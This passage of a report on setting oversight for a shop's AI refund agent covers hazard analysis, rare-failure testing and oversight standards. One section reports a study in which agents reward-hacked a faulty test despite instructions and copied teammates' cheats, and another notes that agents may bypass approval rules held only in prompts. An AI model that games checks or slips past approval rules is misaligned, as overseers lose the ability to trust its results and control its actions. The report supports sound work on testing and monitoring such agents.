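The radiotherapy analysis took 29.5 hours of staff time, nearly half of it from the facilitator. Gilmore and Rowbottom mention another that took 75 hours and one that took 258 hours and listed 409 failures. If an hour of staff time costs the shop $50, these analyses would cost between about $1,500 and $13,000. At a gain of $4 on each of 50,000 requests a year, the agent would recover the cost of the cheapest analysis in under three days and the most expensive in about three and a half weeks. A second independent list would double the cost, which would still be affordable.

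People often don't find time for these analyses. Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, introduced the method in a Finnish children's hospital, where staff proposed 19 subjects for analysis and completed eight. Seven of the other 11 were stopped by lack of time, three because the person in charge thought the analysis unnecessary, and one because the unit couldn't find a suitable process to analyse. The completed analyses took teams of three to six people only two to four hours each. Together they took about 100 staff hours and identified 59 failures. One of the researchers worked in the department and led every session, so a hospital without such a person might complete fewer.

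The teams planned 52 corrective actions. Färlin-Helin and colleagues point out that FMEA studies usually recommend improvements but seldom report whether failures became less common afterwards. This is a large gap in the evidence, because an incomplete list can still be worth making if people fix what is on it, and these trials mostly count what teams wrote down.

People who build AI systems describe similar obstacles. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports early findings from 11 interviews of about half an hour each. The obstacles included time pressure in competitive markets, a shortage of tools, company cultures that didn't support the work, and methods that didn't fit modern software development. The researchers saw a need for searchable records of past incidents, and for tools that make it easy to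 add hazards found in testing to the original list.

Another early interview study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), asked practitioners for their first impressions of FMEA and STPA. The interviewers explained each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten. The practitioners talked through how they might apply each method to a system they knew. Such interviews can show what attracts people to a method or puts them off, but not whether they would complete an analysis or find much with it.

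Dai and Shin (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects. Most of the quality checks covered basic functions and limits on high-risk actions. Developers seldom turned possible risk scenarios into tests of the whole system, and their tests rarely covered unusual inputs, attacks or failures that develop over several steps. Companies may test more than open-source projects do, but the finding is a reason for the shop to turn every scenario on its list into a test, as it can with the dummy card dispute.

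### Lists drafted by language models

A language model can produce a long list quickly and cheaply. For the hiking app, Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to list possible losses and hazards for 20 groups of people the app might affect. It produced 145 losses and 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for under $2. With a person supervising, it then merged similar hazards until 50 remained. Hong and colleagues did not compare the result with a human team's list, so the example doesn't show how much the method misses.

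Several studies have checked how good models' suggestions are. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites one study that found useful information in 64% of responses and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA. Models did worse on HAZOP. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid and that the suggested safeguards were mostly procedures for people to follow. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the STPAs that ChatGPT and Gemini each did alone.

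A list full of errors can still be useful if it contains something that people missed. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) looked for failures missing from two existing expert analyses of software that plans radiotherapy automatically, one listing 68 failures and the other 290. Staff questioned four language models in whatever way they liked and collected 190 suggestions. After they removed duplicates and anything vague, irrelevant or already known, 79 new failures remained. Three of these scored above the high-risk threshold used in an earlier study, and all three concerned confusion over who was responsible for checking the software's work.

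This study is the best evidence so far that models can help, but it had no comparison group. Two human teams often share only about a third of their entries, so a fresh team of experts might also have found dozens of new failures. In the most serious failure reported as new, staff skip a check because they assume the software has done it. Its novelty is debatable because an earlier analysis had included a failure to do necessary checks. Nair and colleagues count the two separately because they attribute them to different causes.

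The models' ratings were much less useful than their suggestions. The models gave the 79 failures an average severity of 7.3 and an average risk priority number of 110, while the experts' averages were 4.1 and 36. The experts may have been too relaxed about software that their own institution had developed, so the models weren't necessarily wrong. But the shop couldn't mix the two sets of ratings in one worksheet. Younus and colleagues also list inconsistent ratings as a weakness of language models in FMEA. All these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models probably write better lists, but the published trials haven't yet measured by how much.

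Siddique is more worried about how the list affects its readers. An engineer who starts from a model's draft may spend most of the time checking its entries, which Siddique guesses would take 60% to 70% of the effort, and little time looking for what it left out. The engineer may also drop a good idea because the model didn't mention it, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the whole analysis. Siddique builds these effects into a mathematical model, but its conclusions rest on assumed values and on research into other kinds of work. There is a small hint of a similar effect in the radiotherapy team at the cancer centre, where a colleague wrote the draft. The other members removed two of its 34 failures and added only four, though this may be because the draft was good.

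People at the shop should write their own list before they look at the model's. This takes little effort, so it is worth doing even though nobody has proved the effect yet. Keeping the two lists separate also lets the shop use the overlap formula, provided someone first removes the model's invalid entries, which would otherwise inflate the estimate.

The model adds less if it misses the same things as the staff. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a person who spots 80% of hazards and an AI system that spots 70%. If their misses are independent, both miss 6% (0.2 × 0.3), and adding the AI system raises coverage from 80% to 94%. But the hazards that the person misses may be hard for the model too. If the model spots only 30% of those, both miss 14%, and coverage rises only to 86%. A model given only the staff's description of the shop will tend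 to miss what they miss, because its questions can't cover a card company that the description doesn't mention.

One way round this is to draw on other people's experience. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* describes a prototype that combines failures from many hospitals' analyses in one database, which staff can query through a language model. Users in several countries found it easy to use, but nobody has yet measured whether it improves their analyses. Online shops could also pool their lists of agent failures, if they were willing to disclose them to competitors.

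The drafting tool can also fail. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to AI tools that do safety analysis and found hazards such as unlogged requests to the model, results credited to the wrong model version, and a tampered system description that steered the analysis. The shop can guard against these by saving the system description, the model version and the model's full reply with the list. It will also need these records to work out which entries are out of date when it changes the returns policy.

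## What tests before launch can show about rare failures

A list of possible failures doesn't tell the shop how often each one will happen. Suppose the shop runs the agent on 10,000 past requests, checks every reply for another customer's address and finds none. The agent may still disclose addresses occasionally. If it did so once in every 20,000 requests on average, it would pass the same test about 61% of the time.

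### The rule of three

If each run fails with probability p, whatever happens on the other runs, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for p, the shop looks for the value that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent has no failures in n independent, representative trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is known as the rule of three. It holds because an agent with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of n trials.

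For the shop, 10,000 clean tests support only the claim that the disclosure rate is below 1 in 3,333. With a disclosure priced at $20,000, the agent was worth using with review at rates up to 1 in 1,600, and without review only at rates below 1 in 10,667. The tests therefore justify a launch with review, for which 4,800 clean tests would have been enough, but not a launch without review, which needs about 32,000. If the shop prices a disclosure at $200,000, either launch needs ten times as many clean tests.

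One failure raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. If 10,000 tests produce one disclosure, the limit is about 1 in 2,100 and the shop can still launch with review. A second disclosure raises the limit to about 1 in 1,590, which is just too high.

Even a good agent can easily fail this test. One that discloses an address once in 50,000 requests is nearly five times better than it needs to be to work alone, yet it has a 47% chance of failing at least once in 32,000 tests. The shop could run fewer tests if it accepted less confidence. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report on self-driving cars, mentions that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components. At that level the 3 becomes 0.7 and the shop would need only about 7,400 tests without a failure, but an agent exactly at the limit would pass half the time.

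### How a clean result can mislead

Ten thousand runs can amount to fewer than 10,000 independent trials. METR, which evaluates AI models, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and varied only on the rest. If the refund agent behaves like that, running each of 1,000 requests ten times gives little more information than running each once, and the limit is closer to 1 in 333 than to 1 in 3,333. All the runs also use the same returns policy, so they count as only one trial of how the agent will read next year's policy.

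The test requests also have to resemble the ones that will arrive after launch. Suppose 1% of customers write from an email address that isn't on their account, and the test set omits them because clerks used to deal with them by phone. If the agent opens the wrong account for one in ten of these customers, it discloses another customer's address once in 1,000 requests, and the shop shouldn't use it even with review. The agent could still complete 100,000 tests from the incomplete set without disclosing an address.

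The list of failure scenarios lets the shop test the doubtful group on purpose. If the shop collects 3,000 such requests and the agent handles them all without a disclosure, the disclosure rate within the group is below 1 in 1,000. Since the group makes up 1% of all requests, it adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate. A random sample of all requests would need 300,000 clean tests to show the same thing.

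The trials must also all test the same version of the agent. If the agent discloses an address on test 6,000 and the shop rewrites its instructions, the count restarts at zero, and the request that exposed the fault is no longer a fair test because the shop changed the instructions in response to it.

Then there are the failures that nobody notices. If the people or programs checking the test replies spot a share s of the disclosures, the limit becomes

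p ≈ 3/(s × n)

If s is 80%, 10,000 tests with no detected failures show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,667, and the shop needs 40,000 such tests before it can let the agent work alone. If s is 30%, the upper limit from 10,000 tests is 1 in 1,000, which is too high for any launch. For the merged customer records in the fault tree, s is close to zero, so no practical number of tests would reveal the failure.

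Tests can also count good replies as failures. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its own measurements, points out that if 2% of the tasks in a test set were broken or unfair, every model would look less than 99% reliable. If the shop's checking program wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000, it will raise about ten false alarms in 10,000 tests, and a person has to look at each one before the shop can count its failures.

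### Failure rates too low to test

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous car does no worse, a developer would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take even longer, because it requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. By the same formula, the shop would need about a million tests to measure a disclosure rate of 1 in 10,667 to within 20%.

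Aircraft software has to meet stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, even a test running 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

A team could also fix bugs as it finds them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, each bug removed cut the failure rate by a factor of about four. If that pattern continued, the team would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of running. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but also states that such tests can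 hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

A failure rate of 1 in 10,667 refunds is modest by these standards. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real life. The refund agent is one, because the shop can replay a year's requests in an afternoon. They add that someone still has to decide whether each answer is right. If each decision costs $1.50, like the clerk's check, 32,000 tests cost $48,000. For an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 50,000, dropping review saves $1.18 a request, or $59,000 a year, so the testing would pay for itself in about ten months.

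Testing can't realistically confirm that a failure that would close the shop happens no more than once in 2 million requests. That would take 6 million tests without such a failure, equal to 120 years of the shop's requests, so the severity cap has to stay.

### The long tail

Discussions of self-driving cars often include the argument that unusual situations never run out, because each kind is rare but there are so many kinds. Suppose customers can present 5,000 kinds of odd request, each of which arrives once in a million requests. Together they make up one request in 200. A test on 10,000 requests will include about 50 of them, nearly all different. If the shop fixes everything that goes wrong in those 50, it has dealt with about 1% of the kinds, and the next year's 50,000 requests will include about 250 more odd requests, nearly all of kinds the test missed.

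The shop can use a formula devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good to estimate the chance that the next request will be of a kind it hasn't seen before. The formula divides the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the total number of requests so far. Here that is 50 in 10,000, or 1 in 200 again.

A long tail of odd requests is a strong argument against relying on testing and fixing to reach a low failure rate. Butler and Finelli's programs improved quickly because a few bugs caused most of the failures. When failures are spread across a long tail, each fix removes only a small share of them. The rule of three still holds, because a random sample contains odd requests in their proper proportion and the limit covers them. A system with a long tail can also have a low failure rate. If 1 in 200 requests is odd, and the agent discloses an address in 1 in 50 of those and never otherwise,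 its overall rate is 1 in 10,000.

The usual reply is to restrict where the system may operate. Kalra and Paddock contrast self-driving cars with air bags, which engineers can test in a laboratory because air bags operate in a few well-defined conditions. Some cars drive themselves only in certain conditions, and their benchmarks would differ from those for a car that drives itself anywhere. The shop could let its agent handle only logged-in customers with one order, paid for with one card in the last 30 days, and send everyone else to a clerk.

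Suppose 80% of requests qualify and odd requests fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000. The shop loses $40,000 a year of the gain from automation, but if the agent works alone, expected disclosures fall from five a year to 0.4, which saves $92,000.

This works only if ordinary software can recognise the boundary. Software can check a login or a payment date, but not whether a message is of a familiar kind, and even a customer with one order and one card can write anything. For messages, it is safer to restrict what the agent can access. An agent that can open only the logged-in customer's record can't disclose a stranger's, however odd the message. The merged records would still be a problem.

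### Extrapolating from a small test to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more out of a small test by running each request many times. The share of runs that produce the bad output is the request's elicitation probability, q. A request that looks safe on a single run may have a q of 1 in 500. The method has four steps:

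1. Measure q for each test request.
2. Convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of requests that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line. The worst of n requests should lie near S = 1/n, which gives ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints b with the opposite sign in this last step.) Converting back gives qₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

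The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. In practice it means that each tenfold increase in requests shrinks −ln q for the worst request by the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 refund requests leads to a disclosure on 0.1% of runs and the worst of 1,000 on 1%. Then −ln q has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. Another third takes it to 3.1, so the worst of 10,000 requests should have a q of about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%. The chance of at least one disclosure in n requests, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, is

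1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

The forecasting method was tested on attempts to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances out of Anthropic's models. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), compared with about 250 for a simpler method. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the other errors must have been far larger than the average. Forecasts of the aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

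That is too imprecise for choosing an oversight level, because the shop's review band spans a factor of less than seven. In a smaller experiment, where the researchers ran each query 100 to 500 times, as the shop would have to, the error for the worst query was only a factor of about 1.5. But the size of the errors suggests that most of those probabilities were large, which makes them easier to forecast.

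The method also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the source changes, and they note that people trying to misuse a model may adapt to it. The forecasts are most useful as a warning. If the worst requests get steadily worse as the test set grows, the shop has a reason to delay the launch even if no run has failed.

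### What tests of agents have measured

Tests can also miss the errors they are meant to find. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) built a testbed around an agent that audits company accounts, described in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*. They prepared 120 bundles of invented financial documents and planted one error, such as a total that didn't match, in each of 100 bundles. They also ran clean versions of those 100, for a total of 220 runs. The agent had two wiring faults that the researchers knew about. It read every document as if it were an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents received nothing to compare.

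The agent reported no errors. The monitoring programs around it produced 10,453 findings, but they looked the same whether or not a bundle contained a planted error. Sorting them by severity levels adapted from a US military standard sent 243 to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking. This greatly reduced how much people had to read, but it doesn't show whether the right findings reached them. Of the 243, 220 came from hidden files that the simulator had wrongly counted as documents.

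Boston and colleagues chose an immature system on purpose, so their result doesn't show that finished agents are untestable, but it does show why a test needs planted errors. The shop can slip 50 wrong addresses into the replies its checkers read. If the checkers find 40, then s, the share of errors they catch, is about 80% and goes into the formula. If they find none, tests in which they reported no errors are almost no evidence that the agent makes few.

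Other tests are better at showing how agents fail than how often. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of three models working with files, spreadsheets and databases. The models repeatedly failed in four ways: they guessed instead of looking things up, replaced missing items with plausible substitutes, let irrelevant data mislead them, and broke down on longer tasks, for instance by sending malformed commands. Substituting for missing items is the most worrying of these for the shop. If a customer gives an order number that doesn't exist, an agent that picks the nearest match will open a stranger's order.

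Roig read only 30 runs per model on each task. By the rule of three, even 30 runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below one in ten. The failure patterns are useful for designing targeted tests, but even precise failure rates wouldn't carry over to other models, because training matters so much. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, did better than V3, which has the same architecture but had less training after the initial stage.

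The best-known measure of what agents can do is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. A refund takes a clerk a few minutes, so the agent may well have ability to spare. But success half the time on long software tasks is almost no evidence of whether an agent fails once in 10,000 short ones.

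METR's data can't reliably estimate very low failure rates. METR fits an S-shaped curve with only two parameters to success rates at different task lengths. If a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long, its curve would reach 99.99% success at tasks of about two seconds. That figure isn't credible, because the curve's shape in the middle determines its values at the ends. METR estimates that measuring even 99% success would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results on 228 tasks. An agent that passed all 228 would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 1 in 76.

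METR expects time horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, which is a fair reason to expect failure rates to keep falling, but the shop still has to measure its own failure rate.

### Failures that spread between agents

All these tests cover one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines agents that can see each other's work. The agents received programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but 7% of agents working alone did so anyway. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, the rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

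Detecting cheating didn't reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. In networks of 256 agents, where submissions carried no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A shop that tested its agent on separate requests, each with an empty history, would have measured something like the 7%. But if the live agent can look up how similar cases ended, one wrongly approved refund may become the precedent for hundreds more. The rule of three doesn't apply here, because the runs are no longer independent and the failure rate has changed.

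It is uncertain how far this applies to refunds, because Vaid used only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models also differed sharply, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Even the susceptible agents stopped cheating when the networks moved on to a second problem, on which none of 3,055 agents cheated. The shop can still test its own agent with little effort by putting a wrongly approved refund into the case history and counting how many of the next hundred similar requests the agent also wrongly approves. It can also keep cases out of the history until a person has checked them.

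### Releasing the agent in stages

Some of what offline tests miss will show up only in live use, so the shop should begin where mistakes do no harm. In shadow running, the agent works on the same live requests as the clerks, but only the clerks' replies and payments are sent. Someone then compares the two sets of decisions. At 50,000 requests a year, the shop collects 4,800 trials in five weeks and 32,000 in about eight months. These requests are current and include kinds that are missing from old records. Shadow running should also reveal wiring faults like those in the audit testbed. But customers never see the agent's replies, so they can't argue with them or try to exploit them, and the later part of each conversation goes untested.

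In the next stage, the agent handles a small volume of real requests and reviewers check its work. If it handles 500 requests in its first week and has misread the returns policy, the shop overpays by at most $7,500 before the weekly check, instead of $60,000. Reviewed requests also count as further tests, discounted by the share of failures that reviewers catch. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the shop needs the equivalent of 22,000 more before the agent can work alone. If reviewers catch 80% of failures, that means 27,500 reviewed requests, or nearly seven months at full volume, during which the agent covers its cost. The calculation assumes that reviewers still catch 80% after months without seeing a failure. Jones and colleagues also suggest using their method at this stage. The shop could rerun a sample of each week's requests many times overnight and check whether the highest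 elicitation probability is rising.

The shop should write down its stopping rules before the first live request. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain each failure away and start counting again. An agent that discloses an address once in 10,667 requests has a 5% chance of passing all 32,000 tests, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once if the shop allows it ten attempts.

One rule might be to halt the agent at once if a disclosure reaches a customer. Another could cover the disclosures that reviewers catch: halt at the third within the first 5,000 requests. With a catch rate of 80%, the second rule would work like this:

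| True disclosure rate | Chance that the rule halts the agent |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,600 | 46% |
| 1 in 10,667 | Under 1% |

The rule almost always stops a bad agent and hardly ever stops a good one. At the rate where reviewed automation only just breaks even, the rule is about as likely to stop an agent as to let it through, but a wrong decision there costs the shop little on average.

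Model updates can invalidate all of this testing. METR's log shows that it added measurements for four successive OpenAI models between November 2025 and April 2026. A shop that always moved to the newest model would never finish eight months of shadow running on any of them. The shop can instead stay on one version for as long as the provider offers it, and save its test requests to replay on the next version. People then need to read only the replies that differ in substance from those they have already checked, and the shop can put the new version through the live stages again at small volume.

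## Rules that turn severity into a level of oversight

After the listing and testing, the shop still has to decide who checks what. Its two teams listed 42 failures, and few have a reliable failure rate, so running the break-even formula on every one is impractical. Organisations with many systems usually want a standing rule that sets the level of oversight from two ratings, how bad a failure could be and how much the system does on its own. Armed forces, regulators and companies have all written such rules. The rules differ mainly in whether higher severity requires more testing, more human approval or more restrictions on what the system can do.

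### Severity and control in a US military standard

The US Department of Defense published its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, in May 2012. It sorts accidents into four severity categories, and an accident falls into a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria.

| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
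| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put three or more people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

For most hazards, the team combines the severity with a probability level, from "frequent" to "improbable", and reads off a risk of High, Serious, Medium or Low. Software gets different treatment. According to the standard, the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and can't come from historical data, because most software is specific to one application. The team therefore rates how much control the software has:

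1. *Autonomous.* The software controls something dangerous, and nobody can detect a fault and step in before the accident.
2. *Semi-autonomous.* The software is in control, but there is time for an independent safety mechanism to step in. This category also includes displays that an operator must act on at once.
3. *Redundant fault tolerant.* The software gives a command that a person or another system has to complete, and there are several independent safeguards against each hazard.
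4. *Influential.* The software informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting.
5. *No safety impact.*

The control category and the severity together give a software criticality index.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
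| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how much work the developers must do. At index 1 they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires neither analysis nor testing.

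In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on the then new standard, Smith (2012) explains that developers who complete the work use the results to reassess the risk. If they don't complete it, the index itself becomes the risk level, so unfinished work at index 1 counts as a High risk. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. This is stricter than the car industry's FMEA table, where a guess that a failure is very rare is enough to rate it Low.

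Leaving out probability is harder to justify for the refund agent than for a missile's software, because tests can measure how often the agent's more common failures occur.

### More verification instead of more people

The closer the index is to 1, the more work engineers must do before launch. The index doesn't require anyone to approve the software's decisions afterwards, but human involvement can change the control category, and so the index. Suppose the shop counts a payment failure as Critical. If the agent's payments take effect at once, the index is 1. If the shop holds each payment for an hour while a separate program checks it, the index is 2. If a supervisor has to release each payment and there are several independent safeguards, the index is 3.

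A supervisor alone would not be enough for category 3, which assumes redundant sources of safety information. A supervisor who sees only the agent's summary has one source, written by the agent being supervised.

The standard also ranks remedies by how well they work. Designing the hazard out ranks first, followed by design changes that reduce the risk, engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Teams should avoid relying on the last group alone for Catastrophic and Critical hazards. Telling a clerk to read every reply is a procedure, so it falls in that group, while preventing the agent from opening any record except the logged-in customer's ranks near the top.

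The shop couldn't adopt the standard unchanged. The standard's control categories concern dangerous hardware, so a literal reading would put a refund agent in category 5. The severity scale is also too coarse. Disclosing an address is Negligible if it costs $20,000, but Catastrophic if the recipient could use the address to find and kill somebody. The shop would have to write its own definitions, which the standard allows with formal approval.

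Index 1 also requires code analysis. The shop can do this for its payment software, but it would learn very little from reading the billions of numbers inside a language model. Buying the model wouldn't avoid the problem, because the standard also covers bought-in software. An autonomous agent with a Catastrophic failure would stay at High unless the shop accepted the risk or reduced the agent's control. Reducing control is usually right for a failure that severe, but the standard gives little help in choosing how to do it. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) similarly criticises the standard for barely defining which remedies suit which level of risk.

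The 2012 edition is still in force with one amendment. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 of September 2023 as the current version. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, describe that change as part of a plan to reduce harm to civilians. They also report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering whether to revise it or adopt a civilian standard. A safety supplement that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued in May still refers to 882E. The tables above follow the original 2012 text.

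### Singapore's move from a matrix to a list of factors

Singapore's first rule, in the 2020 edition of its Model AI Governance Framework, used a matrix of the probability and severity of harm to help organisations choose between three arrangements. A person could make the decision with the AI system's advice, watch the system and take over when necessary, or stay out of the decision. In one of the framework's examples, an online shop recommends products without a person's involvement. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides what to buy.

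IMDA's framework for AI agents, published as version 1.5 in May 2026 and updated in June, still defines risk as a function of likelihood and impact, but it replaces the matrix with lists of factors. The right-hand column applies these factors to the shop.

| Factor | What it affects | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| How much error the work tolerates | Impact | Little, because it handles money |
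| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Names, addresses and purchases |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Can change records as well as read them |
| Reversibility | Impact | Easy for an account closure, impossible for a disclosure |
| Access to outside systems | Both | Sends payments out and takes in messages from strangers |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Fairly low if it follows a set procedure |
| Complexity of the task | Likelihood | Moderate, with many exceptions |
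| Outside supplier | Likelihood | The shop buys the model and can't see inside it |
| Complexity of the system | Likelihood | Low, with one agent and few tools |

A builder can fill in all nine rows before launch without any record of failures. The military standard also uses facts about the design in place of a failure rate, but it treats autonomy differently. IMDA counts autonomy as a cause of errors, because an agent that plans its own steps is less predictable. In the military standard, autonomy matters because nobody can stop an error from doing harm. In the break-even formula, unpredictability raises p, and the inability to intervene lowers d. An agent can have one problem without the other. For example, a rigid program that pays out instantly makes few unpredictable choices, but nobody can stop it in time.

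IMDA doesn't weight the factors or explain how to combine them, so two managers could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about whether to launch.

IMDA advises that a person should approve high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and that users may add their own conditions. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. The refund agent does both on almost every request, so applying this advice literally would send nearly every request to a clerk. But IMDA also calls continuous oversight of every workflow impractical at scale, and elsewhere it suggests requiring approval only for payments above a set amount. Irreversibility alone is therefore too broad a test for the shop. A $15 refund to the wrong person may be impossible to recover, but a $1.50 check on each refund is worthwhile only if that mistake happens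 more than about one time in ten.

IMDA also prefers limits that software enforces to limits that depend on instructions. In its case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" an approval rule that exists only in its prompt. If the shop wants a supervisor to approve refunds above $100, the payment software should block any such refund that lacks approval.

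### Tiers at Dayos and MSD

The framework includes a detailed example from Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells Hero, a platform for automating office work. Dayos used Hero to replace its own ServiceNow system for internal IT requests. The change took 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year.

Before launch, Dayos scored every type of IT ticket on how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to place each type in one of three tiers.

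| Tier | Share of tickets | Typical tickets | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution and acts once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
| 2. Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, corrections to data mappings, failed connections between systems | Finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
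| 3. High severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

For tier 1, the agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Dayos reasons that it can correct any errors without lasting damage because every tier 1 action is reversible. Dayos may reconsider some tier 3 work once better safeguards, such as several agents checking each other, have proven effective.

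The scheme is simple enough for a small shop to copy. It puts severity before likelihood, takes into account whether review is practical, and keeps some work away from the agent instead of relying on approval to make everything safe. But this is the company's own account of a product it sells, and it gives no error rates, number of tickets or comparison with the old system. The licence saving is not evidence that the tiers are set correctly.

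Some of the placements look doubtful. Resetting a password is reversible, but its consequences may not be, because an impostor who requests the reset can copy confidential files before anyone changes the password back. Asking the user to confirm the agent's proposal doesn't prevent this, since the impostor would be the one confirming it. The boundary between an "access request" in tier 1 and a "permission modification" in tier 3 also needs a precise definition, especially as the agent judges how urgent and complex each ticket is. A misjudgement could leave a ticket without the engineer it needed.

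MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels by their agency, which includes their permissions, the data they can use and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those above them may need an architecture review and testing. MSD is also building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and it won't permit the highest levels until this is in place. As the stakes rise, Dayos adds an engineer, whereas MSD adds scrutiny before launch and automatic limits afterwards, much as the military standard does.

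### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act legally requires risk management and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. A refund agent for an online shop would probably not count as high-risk.

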